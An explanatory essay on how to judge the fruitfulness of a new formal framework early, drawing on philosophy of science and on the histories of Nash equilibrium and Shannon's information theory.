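# Judging the fruitfulness of a new formal framework before decades of use

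## What does it mean for a formal framework to be fruitful?

A formal framework is a set of definitions, rules and basic results that people can use to state and work on a family of questions. Its fruitfulness, which some philosophers of science call fertility or fecundity, is its capacity to yield new results, solvable problems and uses beyond the original ones. In game theory, for example, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In information theory, researchers measure messages in bits and compute how many of them a noisy channel can carry. Bayesian networks are diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. Researchers now use all three frameworks far outside the problems their inventors built them for.

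Somebody who has to judge a new framework cannot observe its fruitfulness directly. A mathematician or an AI system presents a dozen definitions and a few first results, and any uses that would justify years of work on them lie in the future. There are also too many candidates. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that proposed hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood". Schindler and Duerr (2025) quote this line at the start of *Chris Haufe’s Fruitfulness*, their review of a recent book on the subject. AI systems that draft definitions and prove theorems add to the number of proposals, and there is time and money to pursue only a few.

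### Frameworks, theorems and theories

A formal framework is closer to a language than to a theorem or an empirical theory. A careful reader or a proof-checking program can settle early on whether a theorem's proof is sound, and observations can contradict an empirical theory. In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* (Carnap, 1983; first published in 1950), the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap used the whole numbers to explain how a framework differs. To talk about numbers, a speaker adopts numerals, the general word "number", expressions such as "prime" and "greater than", variables that range over numbers, and rules for using them. Within this framework, logic settles whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred. Carnap called such questions internal. Whether to adopt the framework is an external question, which on his view has no true or false answer. It calls for a practical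 decision, which can be judged only as "more or less expedient, fruitful, conducive to the aim" of the language.

In physics, the choice of number system matters even though no measurement can settle it. Every measurement of length yields a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers), so physicists could restrict their coordinates to rational numbers and never contradict an experiment. But the diagonal of a square with side 1 has length √2, which is not rational. With only rational coordinates, ordinary geometry would no longer apply, and calculations would become far more complicated. Carnap concluded that physicists use the real numbers mainly because the mathematics is simpler.

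Carnap also held that the decision to use a framework is practical, but that whether its use will prove expedient and fruitful is a question "of a factual, empirical nature", with answers that come in degrees. If he is right, an evaluator can be correct or mistaken about a framework's prospects and can have evidence about them. W. V. Quine, Carnap's best-known critic, saw no sharp line between adopting a language and accepting claims stated in it. Real frameworks partly support Quine's view, since they come with theorems and often with claims about how people or machines behave. An evaluator can check these theorems and claims immediately, but the framework may prove unfruitful even if they are all correct.

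### Laws, questions and solvable problems

Carnap defined a fruitful concept in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) as part of his account of explication, the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one. He asked that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", which are empirical laws if the concept is about the world and theorems if it belongs to logic. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) examines the passage closely. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept with one that excludes whales, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, because they expected to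 find more laws about the new class.

Taken literally, the definition measures fruitfulness by counting universal statements, but a count can't distinguish a trivial concept from a useful one. Say that a whole number is *grand* if it is greater than 1,000. Adding 1 to a grand number gives a grand number, as does adding 2, 3, and so on, so the concept yields infinitely many true universal statements. The concept of a prime number, a whole number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself, also yields infinitely many. But these include the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap never addressed the difficulty that trivial variations can multiply any statement indefinitely. Weighting each theorem by the length of its proof would not solve the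 problem, because long proofs of dull facts are also easy to produce, for example by multiplying two thousand-digit numbers and writing out every step.

The two concepts differ in what their theorems connect. The facts about grand numbers restate the order of the whole numbers, which everybody already knew. Unique factorisation connects the primes to every whole number above 1, and mathematicians use it to reason about fractions, divisors and remainders. Carnap made a similar point in discussing *Piscis*, writing that a scientific concept is more fruitful the more one can connect it with other concepts.

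In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed fruitfulness last among five standard criteria for choosing between theories, after accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. A fruitful theory, he wrote, should "disclose new phenomena or previously unnoted relationships among those already known". The second half of this definition applies easily to formal work, and it rules out the grand numbers. But it doesn't help to compare two frameworks that have each disclosed new relationships.

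Ivani (2018), in *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness*, finds such definitions too loose to settle real disputes. For example, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss called his field's turn towards internal psychological mechanisms fruitful, citing the hypotheses and discoveries that followed, while the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould saw "narrow, and often barren, speculation" in the same field. Ivani proposes defining fruitfulness as a research programme's capacity to develop. She would compare programmes by the tools researchers use to extend them, above all their research questions and their discovery heuristics, the routines by which they arrive at hypotheses.

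The standard question in the dominant programme of evolutionary psychology is what function a trait has, and only functions qualify as answers. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd suggested asking instead which evolutionary factors may have shaped the trait, which allows functions but also byproducts of other adaptations, genetic linkage and patterns inherited from a species' ancestors. The programme's heuristics are narrow in the same way. Researchers either start from a trait and imagine which ancestral problem it solved, or start from an ancestral problem and imagine a trait that would solve it. Both methods produce many hypotheses, but Ivani gives no credit for this because a proliferation of hypotheses may be a sign of sloppiness. Counting hypotheses in an empirical field therefore has the same problem as counting theorems. The philosopher Edouard Machery has defended the methods, arguing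 that they narrow the range of hypotheses to consider. Ivani replies that they exclude plausible rivals and admit weak hypotheses that happen to be about adaptation.

Of these accounts, Ivani's would be the easiest to apply early, because a framework's questions and routines can be inspected from the start. But judging them requires knowing which answers a good question should allow. Lloyd could fault the question about function because biologists had already learned how byproducts and linkage shape traits. In a field that is new to everyone, nobody has that kind of knowledge yet.

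In *Fruitfulness* (2024), the book that Schindler and Duerr review, the philosopher Chris Haufe says that fruitfulness is about "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems". A family is a set of problems that can be solved with the same pattern of argument. In Newton's mechanics, for example, the treatment that works for elliptical orbits also works for orbits in the shape of any other conic section, such as a parabola. Haufe therefore values a way of setting up problems that brings solutions within reach, rather than a particular law or solved problem. Seventeenth-century mathematicians adopted techniques that nobody could properly justify before the mature calculus. According to Haufe, they did so because they learned from them how to set up further problems. The concept of a grand number is not at all fruitful in this sense, because it doesn't make any problem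 that people already had easier to solve.

### Truth, faithfulness and popularity

Fruitfulness is easy to confuse with other merits, such as truth. Every theorem about grand numbers is true, but that does not make the concept fruitful. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits, a picture that physicists later abandoned, yet it transformed the physics of its day. Kuhn observes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that Bohr's atom and Max Planck's law of radiation quickly persuaded many physicists even though, across physical science as a whole, both "created many more problems than they solved". On Haufe's account that could count in their favour, provided the new problems were solvable.

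Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that a framework's fruitfulness is in tension with its faithfulness to the concept it formalises. Nobody could learn anything new from an exact concept that agreed with the informal one in every respect, so the gain has to come from the differences. In their history of logic, Aristotle gained exactness by narrowing the subject in two steps. He defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows by necessity, which excluded the inductions, analogies and examples that Greek debaters also used. His formal system then allowed only arguments with two premises and one conclusion, built from sentences of four forms, such as "All A is B".

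Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that replacing ordinary concepts with exact ones does not solve a philosophical problem but serves only "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of these problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so losing the original wording is no great loss. Both points apply to judging a measure of information that ignores what messages mean. Ignoring meaning does not show that the measure is barren, but it does limit what we can learn about meaning from its theorems.

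Popularity is the merit that evaluators can most easily measure, but they should be wary of it because it can depend on reputation as well as content. Kuhn tells how Lord Rayleigh, by then a famous physicist, sent the British Association a paper on some paradoxes of electrodynamics, and his name was accidentally left off. The association rejected the paper as the work of some "paradoxer", then accepted it with profuse apologies once his name was restored. Popularity can also help to produce the results that later seem to vindicate a framework, because a framework with many users gets more articles, instruments and experiments than a neglected one of equal merit.

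### Accepting a framework and pursuing it

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists make two separate decisions about an idea. To accept it is to believe it or rely on it. To pursue it is to spend effort on developing it. An engineer who certifies a bridge with a new method of calculation accepts the method, and a student who gives a year to finding out what the method can do pursues it. A one-in-twenty chance of great usefulness might well justify the student's year, and it would be no basis for certifying the bridge. (Carnap's "acceptance" of a framework means only the decision to use its forms of expression, with no belief attached, and so it sits somewhere between the two.)

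Fruitfulness bears mainly on the second decision. Hugh Lacey, whom Ivani cites as a critic, removes it from the list of values relevant to accepting theories because he thinks it pertains more to taking them up provisionally. Laudan also proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its rate of progress exceeds that of every rival, where the rate is the problem-solving effectiveness of its theories over time. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt 1990) summarises and criticises this rule in light of a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule works poorly for new frameworks because a rate needs a history, and a month-old framework with two solved problems has almost none.

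### Faith or recognition

Kuhn thought that the evidence cannot settle early choices. *Structure* is about paradigms, the shared models of good research that organise a science, but its argument applies to frameworks with little change. A new paradigm has usually solved only a few of its problems, and those imperfectly. Copernicus's astronomy hardly improved on Ptolemy's predictions of planetary positions until Kepler reworked it. Defenders of the older view can extend it to meet the challenge, and they can point to things that only it explains. The phlogiston theory of combustion explained how a combustible gas could be prepared from carbon, which Lavoisier's oxygen theory could not do even after it had won. Decisive arguments tend to come late. Foucault's pendulum, which demonstrates the earth's rotation, came three centuries after Copernicus. Kuhn concluded that the choice rests on future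 promise, and that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith".

The faith can have grounds. The old paradigm's failures prepare people for a change, and a few are drawn to the new one because it seems neater or simpler. Kuhn argues that without those few, nobody would develop the candidate far enough for hard-headed arguments to become available. In a later postscript, which McMullin quotes, Kuhn allowed that there are good reasons for choosing a theory, including fruitfulness, but held that they "function as values", which different scientists may apply differently.

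Haufe calls the difficulty the puzzle of promise: what justifies scientists in expecting much of a new paradigm when only the old one has a record of solved problems? Haufe thinks Kuhn's criteria do not solve the puzzle. On Haufe's reading, Kuhn's only reason for trusting them is that the scientific community rewards theories that satisfy them, and a community might as easily reward hilariousness. Schindler and Duerr reject this as a misreading of Kuhn. Haufe's own answer is that scientists need a warrant for using a frame, meaning a way of structuring problems, not for believing anything. A first result, however limited, displays a pattern that other problems might share, and practitioners can then judge whether the analogy is apt "more or less instantaneously". Simplicity and symmetry help because they make a frame easier to use, and scientists can notice them without having worked with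 the frame before. If Haufe is right, early evaluation is not very hard, because one can show the framework to competent people and ask for their judgment.

Schindler and Duerr raise several objections, the most damaging of which is that Haufe says little about what a scientific problem is and even less about what makes one solvable. An expert who judges that a new framework makes a class of problems solvable is making a forecast, which later work may refute. Yet Haufe leaves truth and empirical fit out of the account and holds that the validity of an analogy is largely a matter of agreement among practitioners, which makes it hard to explain what a mistaken expert got wrong. This also brings fruitfulness uncomfortably close to popularity. Newton's case is evidence against this view, because his method for ellipses carried over for a reason that doesn't depend on agreement among astronomers,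 namely that a body under an inverse-square attraction moves along a conic section.

An evaluator can sometimes tell early that a formal framework makes a problem solvable. If the framework turns the problem into a system of linear equations, for example, general methods for solving such systems already exist, and the evaluator can verify the reduction as soon as it appears. But this works only for problems that somebody has already translated into the framework, not for the unexpected families of problems that Haufe's definition is about.

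Schindler and Duerr also object to Haufe's insistence that solved problems do not help with the puzzle. The claim is trivial if it means that solved problems are not the complete answer, and obviously wrong, they think, if it means that solved problems give no grounds for hope at all. The successes in Newton's *Principia* gave readers an inductive reason to expect more. When the early successes are few and modest, the strength of such a reason has to be judged from track records, because philosophical argument will not settle it.

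Haufe's claim about speed can be tested against the historical record. If practitioners recognise apt frameworks almost at once, then experts who met the great frameworks when they were new should mostly have seen their promise, and should have passed over most of the failures. Kuhn remarked that the scientists who follow aesthetic appeal early on often turn out to be wrong, which is some reason to doubt that experts passed over most of the failures, though he gave no figures.

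## Why did Nash equilibrium wait decades for recognition?

In November 1949 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* received a one-page note by John Nash, a twenty-one-year-old graduate student in mathematics at Princeton. It gave the definition of equilibrium that game theorists still use, and Nash shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for it. Economists made little use of the definition for most of the years between. Some of the ablest mathematicians alive were among the first to see it, so the case is a good test of Haufe's claim that competent practitioners recognise an apt framework almost at once.

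### A game with three equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each strategy on the player's list (the pure strategies), and its payoff is the resulting average. The historian of economics Nicola Giocoli gives the modern definition in *Nash Equilibrium* (Giocoli, 2004). A combination of strategies s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ that this player could use instead,

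uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s*₋ᵢ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everybody else.

Suppose two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. The table lists the first hunter's payoff first.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
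| --- | --- | --- |
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. When they choose differently, either would gain by switching. To find the mixed equilibrium, let the partner hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag gives 4p on average and hunting hare gives 3, so the two are equal when p = 3/4. If both hunters choose stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by doing anything else. Each gets 3 on average, which is no more than a hare hunter gets for certain.

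Knowing these payoffs exactly is not enough to predict what the hunters will do. Stag pays more, but it is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the partner will choose it too. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 prize with Nash, later proposed a measure of this risk. In games of this size, it is the product of what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is the less risky equilibrium, although it pays both hunters less. Other games have far more equilibria. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* describes two people who each claim a whole number of dollars from $100 and get nothing if their claims add up to more than $100. Each of the 101 ways to divide the money exactly is an equilibrium.

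### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

The proof in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) replaced that proof with one based on an older theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. By Brouwer's theorem, if a continuous rule moves the points of a solid region without holes, such as a disc or a square, and never takes a point outside it, at least one point stays where it is.

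The combinations of mixed strategies in a finite game form such a region. In the stag hunt it is a square, because two probabilities describe any combination. Nash then defined a rule for moving between combinations. For each pure strategy, the rule finds how much the player would gain by switching to it from the current mixture, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to the probability of that strategy, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again sum to 1. For example, if both hunters choose stag with probability 1/2, the expected payoff is 2 for stag, 3 for hare and 2.5 for the mixture. The gain is 0.5 for hare and 0 for stag. Hare's weight rises to 1, the total is 1.5, and the probability of stag falls to 1/3.

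The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some combination unchanged. That combination must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one has a payoff no higher than the mixture's, so its gain is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the total would exceed 1 and the probability of the zero-gain strategy would shrink. No probability shrinks, because the combination is unchanged, so no strategy offers a gain. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't explain why players would reach one.

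### What a reader could see in 1951

Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has an equilibrium. The rival theory came from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern that had founded the field. For games with three or more players, they assumed that players would form coalitions, and they proposed a solution, now called the stable set, that some games do not have.

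In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, one player has a strategy that guarantees winning at least a certain amount, and the other has a strategy that guarantees losing no more than that amount. Nash showed that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs of these strategies. His definition therefore gave the accepted solution in the only class of games that had one.

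Nash also had a programme for cooperative games, in which an umpire enforces agreements. He proposed to treat the steps of the negotiation as moves in a larger game without enforced agreements, and to use that game's equilibrium value as the value of the original game. He reported that he had done this for all finite two-person cooperative games, and published the details in 1953. There he derived the same bargaining solution both from a model of the negotiation and from a short list of axioms.

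The 1951 article included a solution to a three-player poker game, but it also showed the concept's weaknesses. Its examples included games with several equilibria and one game with an equilibrium that Nash called unstable. His thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, was optimistic and wrote in his report that the work "may open up many hitherto untouched problems".

### The first reactions

In the best-known account, from Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, von Neumann interrupted him after a few sentences and said, "That's trivial, you know. That's just a fixed point theorem." Nash gave a milder version in the *Interview with Abel Laureate John F. Nash Jr* (Raussen and Skau, 2015), recalling that von Neumann asked whether he had used the fixed-point theorem and then made general remarks such as "Of course, this works." Nash said this some 65 years after the meeting and died before he could check the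 transcript. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, report that Nash described von Neumann to one of them as a "European gentleman" who did not enthusiastically support the approach.

Neither of Nash's accounts contains the word "trivial", but there is other evidence that von Neumann was cool towards the idea. At a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the mathematician Harold Kuhn, a fellow student of Nash's at Princeton, said that von Neumann and Morgenstern had criticised Nash's theory publicly on several occasions. Von Neumann saw at once how the proof worked, but he thought that nobody could analyse games outside the two-person zero-sum class without considering coalitions.

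The first experiment on Nash equilibrium also went badly for the concept. In January 1950, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two players at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Tucker soon turned this game into the story of the prisoner's dilemma. Over 100 rounds, the players did not settle on the equilibrium of mutual defection. According to Nasar, quoted in a reader's comment on Econlib's *John Nash RIP* (2015), von Neumann apparently agreed with Dresher and Flood that players tend to "split the difference".

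Another reader there recalls that Nash criticised the design. The experimenters apparently thought that a long series of rounds allowed an equilibrium with cooperation. Nash pointed out that a known last round rules this out. Both players will defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the recollection is right, the result is worse for Nash's concept as a prediction, since the players also departed from the equilibrium of the 100-round game. Nash and three colleagues published further experiments in 1954, which gave mixed support to the solution concepts they compared. According to Holt and Roth, laboratory players in later decades moved quickly to equilibrium in some games and stayed far from it in others.

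Economists who understood the mathematics of Nash equilibrium objected to its assumptions. Giocoli cites Martin Shubik in 1952 and Leonid Hurwicz in 1953 as early critics of how much the concept seemed to demand of players' minds, since they must know the whole game and correctly anticipate one another. Shubik, one of the few economists who worked alongside the Princeton mathematicians, repeatedly denied that the concept was relevant to economics, but he later changed his mind and made it central to his 1959 book on competition between a few large firms.

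Economists soon applied Nash's result to a central problem of economic theory, one unrelated to poker or coalitions. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used it to prove that, under certain conditions, there are prices at which supply meets demand in every market. But they used the result as a mathematical tool, and few economists concluded that it described how rational people behave.

Nash equilibrium spread slowly. Giocoli quotes a study that found only 63 citations of Nash's 1950 note from 1966 to 1983, or three or four a year. This count understates use because it leaves out citations of his 1951 article and authors who used the idea without a reference, but hardly by enough to change the conclusion. A popular 1970 game theory textbook mentioned the concept on two pages and then not again in the more than three hundred that followed.

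### Making the concept usable

*Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) argues that technical problems had to be solved before the concept could be applied generally. Following von Neumann, Nash represented every game as one in which each player makes a single choice, picking a complete plan before play begins. This representation works poorly when players move in turn or know different things.

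Nash equilibrium can allow foolish plans when players take turns. Suppose the second hunter in a stag hunt sees the first one's choice but plans to hunt hare whatever happens, and the first therefore hunts hare. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing plans alone. But if the first did go after the stag, the second would do better to join in, getting 4 instead of 3. In 1965 Selten required plans to be optimal from every point the game could reach, even points the players do not expect to reach. Under this requirement, which he called subgame perfection, the second hunter joins a stag hunter, so the first, foreseeing this, hunts stag and both get 4. In 1975 he added a stricter test, requiring that an equilibrium survive occasional mistakes by the players.

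In 1967–68 Harsanyi modeled games whose players know different things. A bidder at an auction, for example, does not know what the object is worth to the other bidders. In Harsanyi's models, chance gives each player a type, such as a high or low valuation, which only that player observes, while everybody knows the probabilities. In 1973 he used similar reasoning to explain mixed equilibria without assuming that players toss coins. Suppose each hunter's taste for hare varies slightly from day to day and only that hunter knows it. Each hunts stag on the days when the taste is weaker, about three days in four. To the partner, this looks like choosing stag at random with probability 3/4.

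In 1974, Robert Aumann extended Nash equilibrium to let players act on shared signals. If both hunters in a stag hunt watch the same coin and hunt stag on heads and hare on tails, neither gains by ignoring it. These correlated equilibria satisfy linear inequalities, so they are often much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Thomas Schelling had argued in 1960 that custom or some conspicuous feature can lead players to one equilibrium among many.

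These additions gave economists a common method for problems that had been awkward exceptions. William Vickrey's 1961 analysis of auctions, published in a specialised finance journal, did not fit the theory of perfectly competitive markets, but economists trained on Harsanyi's models saw it as a standard example. According to Harsanyi, game theorists turned to non-cooperative games between about 1970 and 1980. Giocoli considers David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990) the true landmark of the concept's entry into textbooks. Game theorists then helped the US Federal Communications Commission design auctions of radio spectrum, which raised billions of dollars. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price had meanwhile reached a closely related definition while studying animal behaviour, at first without noticing the connection to Nash.

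### Two explanations of the delay

Giocoli attributes the delay to a mismatch between Nash's work and the questions economists were asking. Since the 1930s, leading economists had wanted to know how people revise their plans and expectations until an economy reaches equilibrium. Nash's published papers defined equilibrium but did not explain how players reach it. His doctoral thesis did offer something on this question, in a section he dropped from the 1951 article. Under what he called the "mass-action" interpretation, each position in the game has a large population of players, and each round matches one player drawn at random from each population. Players don't need to understand the whole game or reason about the others. They only learn from experience how well each strategy pays. If the share of each population using each strategy is stable, and players use only the strategies that pay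 best, the shares form an equilibrium.

Giocoli believes that this section could have interested economists in the concept at once. Ken Binmore, another game theorist, disagrees. He notes that the argument resembles Augustin Cournot's 1838 account of two competing firms that keep adjusting to each other's output, an account economists had harshly criticised as short-sighted. He thinks Nash's concept succeeded because it freed economists from describing the adjustment. Giocoli replies that the concept took decades to succeed with economists.

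There are better reasons to doubt that the omission mattered much. Nash assumed that the share of a population playing each strategy was stable, so he had not shown how a population would reach those shares. At the Nobel seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull proved that the result depends on how people adjust. If they only imitate strategies already in use, a population of first hunters who all hunt stag can face a population of second hunters who all hunt hare, and nothing will change because neither group contains anyone to imitate, even though this is not an equilibrium. By Giocoli's own account, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published an early evolutionary argument of this kind in 1957, and the concept still had to wait. Weibull also remarked in 1994 that the mass-action interpretation had been largely unknown until recently, so economists had adopted the concept without it. The clash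 of questions remains a plausible cause of the objections in the 1950s, but the missing pages probably did not delay the concept's recognition by thirty years.

Myerson's explanation that technical gaps had to be filled first fits the dates better, because wide use followed the work of Selten, Harsanyi and Aumann. But it doesn't explain why the gaps stayed open so long. Nash published an example of an unstable equilibrium in 1951, and Selten's first refinement came fourteen years later. Few people were working on the problem. Harsanyi recalled that Nash's papers at first led game theorists to work much harder on new solutions for cooperative games. Harold Kuhn added that the subject was too mathematical for most economists and that military agencies paid for much of the research, which went into problems such as missile defence and duels between fighter aircraft. In Laudan's terms, the technical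 gaps explain why economists did not accept the concept, while Harsanyi's and Kuhn's accounts explain why so few pursued it.

### Would the early signs have been enough?

The proof that an equilibrium always exists was, on its own, a weak sign of fruitfulness, because a worthless definition that counted every combination of strategies as a solution would also give every game a solution. A useful concept must always give an answer and also exclude a great deal. Nash's concept excluded all but one combination in his poker game. In the division of $100, it excluded most pairs of claims but none of the 101 exact splits, so it did not predict who would get what. Any serious generalisation had to agree with the minimax theorem, so that test could rule out bad candidates but could not show that Nash's concept was good.

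The programme for cooperative games was a stronger sign, because it promised to replace two separate theories with one and Nash had already carried it out for two players. With the Arrow–Debreu proof added in 1954, an evaluator had good reason to recommend that a few able people spend some years on the concept, but no reason to rely on it for predictions, given the RAND results and the fact that a game can have many equilibria.

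Reputation favored the cooperative theory that took up half of the 1944 book, which was written by a famous mathematician and drew enthusiastic reviews. Harsanyi said in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (1994) that the reviewers' optimistic predictions were gradually coming true, but he also told the seminar that the book's stable sets had very few empirical applications. The reviewers were right about game theory, but they could not have known that its main tool, Nash equilibrium, was still missing.

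None of this would have let anyone in 1951 foresee how successful the concept would become. Selten told the Nobel seminar that nobody would have foretold its impact on social science, and that its use in biology completely surprised most game theorists. This counts against Haufe's claim about speed, at least in its simple form. Tucker saw promise in the work, but von Neumann, the leading expert, understood it immediately and underrated it.

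Game theorists still disagree about how to interpret Nash equilibrium. Holt and Roth list three readings: advice that no player has a reason to reject, the resting point of a process of adjustment, and an agreement that needs no enforcement. Others have tried to derive equilibrium from what players know. A 1988 result of this kind requires that the players' payoffs, rationality and beliefs all be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. Giocoli concluded in 2004 that the concept still lacked a compelling interpretation, and the essay *Game theory* (2020) treats the extra assumptions behind it, and the fact that a game can have several equilibria, as open problems. Meanwhile, American hospitals fill their training posts through a clearinghouse that Roth helped to design, where it is an equilibrium for applicants to list their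 true preferences.

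## How soon did information theory and Bayesian networks show their worth?

Information theory and Bayesian networks showed their worth within about five years, though people often say they needed decades, as Nash equilibrium did. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published information theory's most surprising result in the same paper as its definitions, and specialists were building on it within five years. Bayesian networks took about five years to overcome the main objection to using probability in artificial intelligence. Engineers took longer to design codes that came close to the limit Shannon had proved.

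### A limit on what a noisy channel can carry

Telephone and telegraph engineers knew that noise corrupts messages, but they had no general measure of how much a noisy line could carry. In the 1920s Harry Nyquist worked out how signalling speed depends on the range of frequencies a line transmits, and Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information with a logarithm. Neither theory accounted for noise. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated both the message source and the noise as random processes.

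Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time is more predictable, and its entropy is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5 bit. Shannon proved that entropy is the limit of compression, so a long record of the 11% coin's tosses can shrink to about half a binary digit per toss, but no further without losing part of the record.

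Now take a channel that transmits binary digits and flips 11% of them at random. Since 89% of the digits arrive intact, one might say that it carries 0.89 bit per use. Shannon explained why this is wrong. Suppose the noise is so bad that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the digits will still match by chance, so a line sending 1,000 digits a second would get credit for 500 bits, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The receiver's trouble is not knowing which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty about the input that remains once the receiver has the output. The capacity of a channel is the largest value of this difference over all ways of using it:

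C = max [H(x) − H_y(x)]

Here H(x) is the entropy of the input, and H_y(x) is its remaining entropy when the output is known. In Shannon's example, noise corrupts 1% of the digits. H_y(x) is then 0.081 bit per digit, so 1,000 digits a second carry 919 bits, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors.

A receiver would need a list of the flipped digits to repair a message sent over the 11% channel. That list is a record of tosses of the 11% coin, so it takes 0.5 bit per digit. H(x) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, so the capacity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit per use.

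This number matters because of Shannon's theorem about noisy channels. At any rate below capacity, a suitable code makes errors as rare as the users like, and at rates above capacity no code can do so. Repetition, the obvious defence against noise, works much less well. If the sender transmits every digit three times over the 11% channel and the receiver takes a majority vote, 3.4% of the decoded digits are wrong. Sending five copies reduces this to 1.1%, but it also lowers the rate from a third of a bit per use to a fifth, and the rate would have to fall to zero to get rid of errors altogether. Shannon remarked that one would expect this of any method, but that "This is by no means true". If the sender encodes the message in longer and longer blocks, errors can become ever rarer while the rate stays at 0.4 or even 0.49.

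The proof uses a code chosen at random. With blocks of 1,000 digits and a rate of 0.4, the sender needs 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords from the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks. The noise usually flips about 110 digits, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips. Any received block could therefore have come from about 2⁵⁰⁰ blocks, and the receiver goes wrong only if a second codeword is among them. The expected number of such codewords is 2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁵⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.6 it is 2¹⁰⁰, and the receiver cannot tell which codeword was sent. The count of flip patterns is rough, but the allowance for unlucky blocks matters less as the blocks grow. Since the average error over all random codes at a rate of 0.4 is tiny, at least one code must be good, and Shannon pointed out that almost all of them are.

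This argument doesn't identify a good code, and using one would be infeasible because the receiver would have to compare each block with 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords. Shannon admitted that nobody had explicitly described codes that approach the limit, except in trivial and limiting cases. He did include one exact example, found with a method of his colleague Richard Hamming. The noise either leaves a block of seven digits intact or corrupts exactly one of them, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. Identifying which one occurred takes 3 bits, so each block can carry at most 4 bits of message. Hamming's code reaches that limit with four message digits and three check digits, and it corrects every error. Shannon called the example "somewhat unrealistic", since real noise is less orderly, but it let a reader in 1948 check by hand that a code can reach capacity.

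### Doob's doubts and the bandwagon

The probabilist Joseph Doob reviewed Shannon's paper in 1949, and the American Mathematical Society's post *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints the review. Doob summarised the theorem about noisy channels correctly, but complained that the discussion was suggestive rather than mathematical and that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The information theorist Thomas Cover recalls in *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, a collection of tributes by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, that Doob later took this back many times. Some engineers, by contrast, found the paper too mathematical, with its twenty-three theorems. Cover writes that all of Shannon's assertions proved correct, and that mathematicians could complete the sketchier proofs along the lines he had given.

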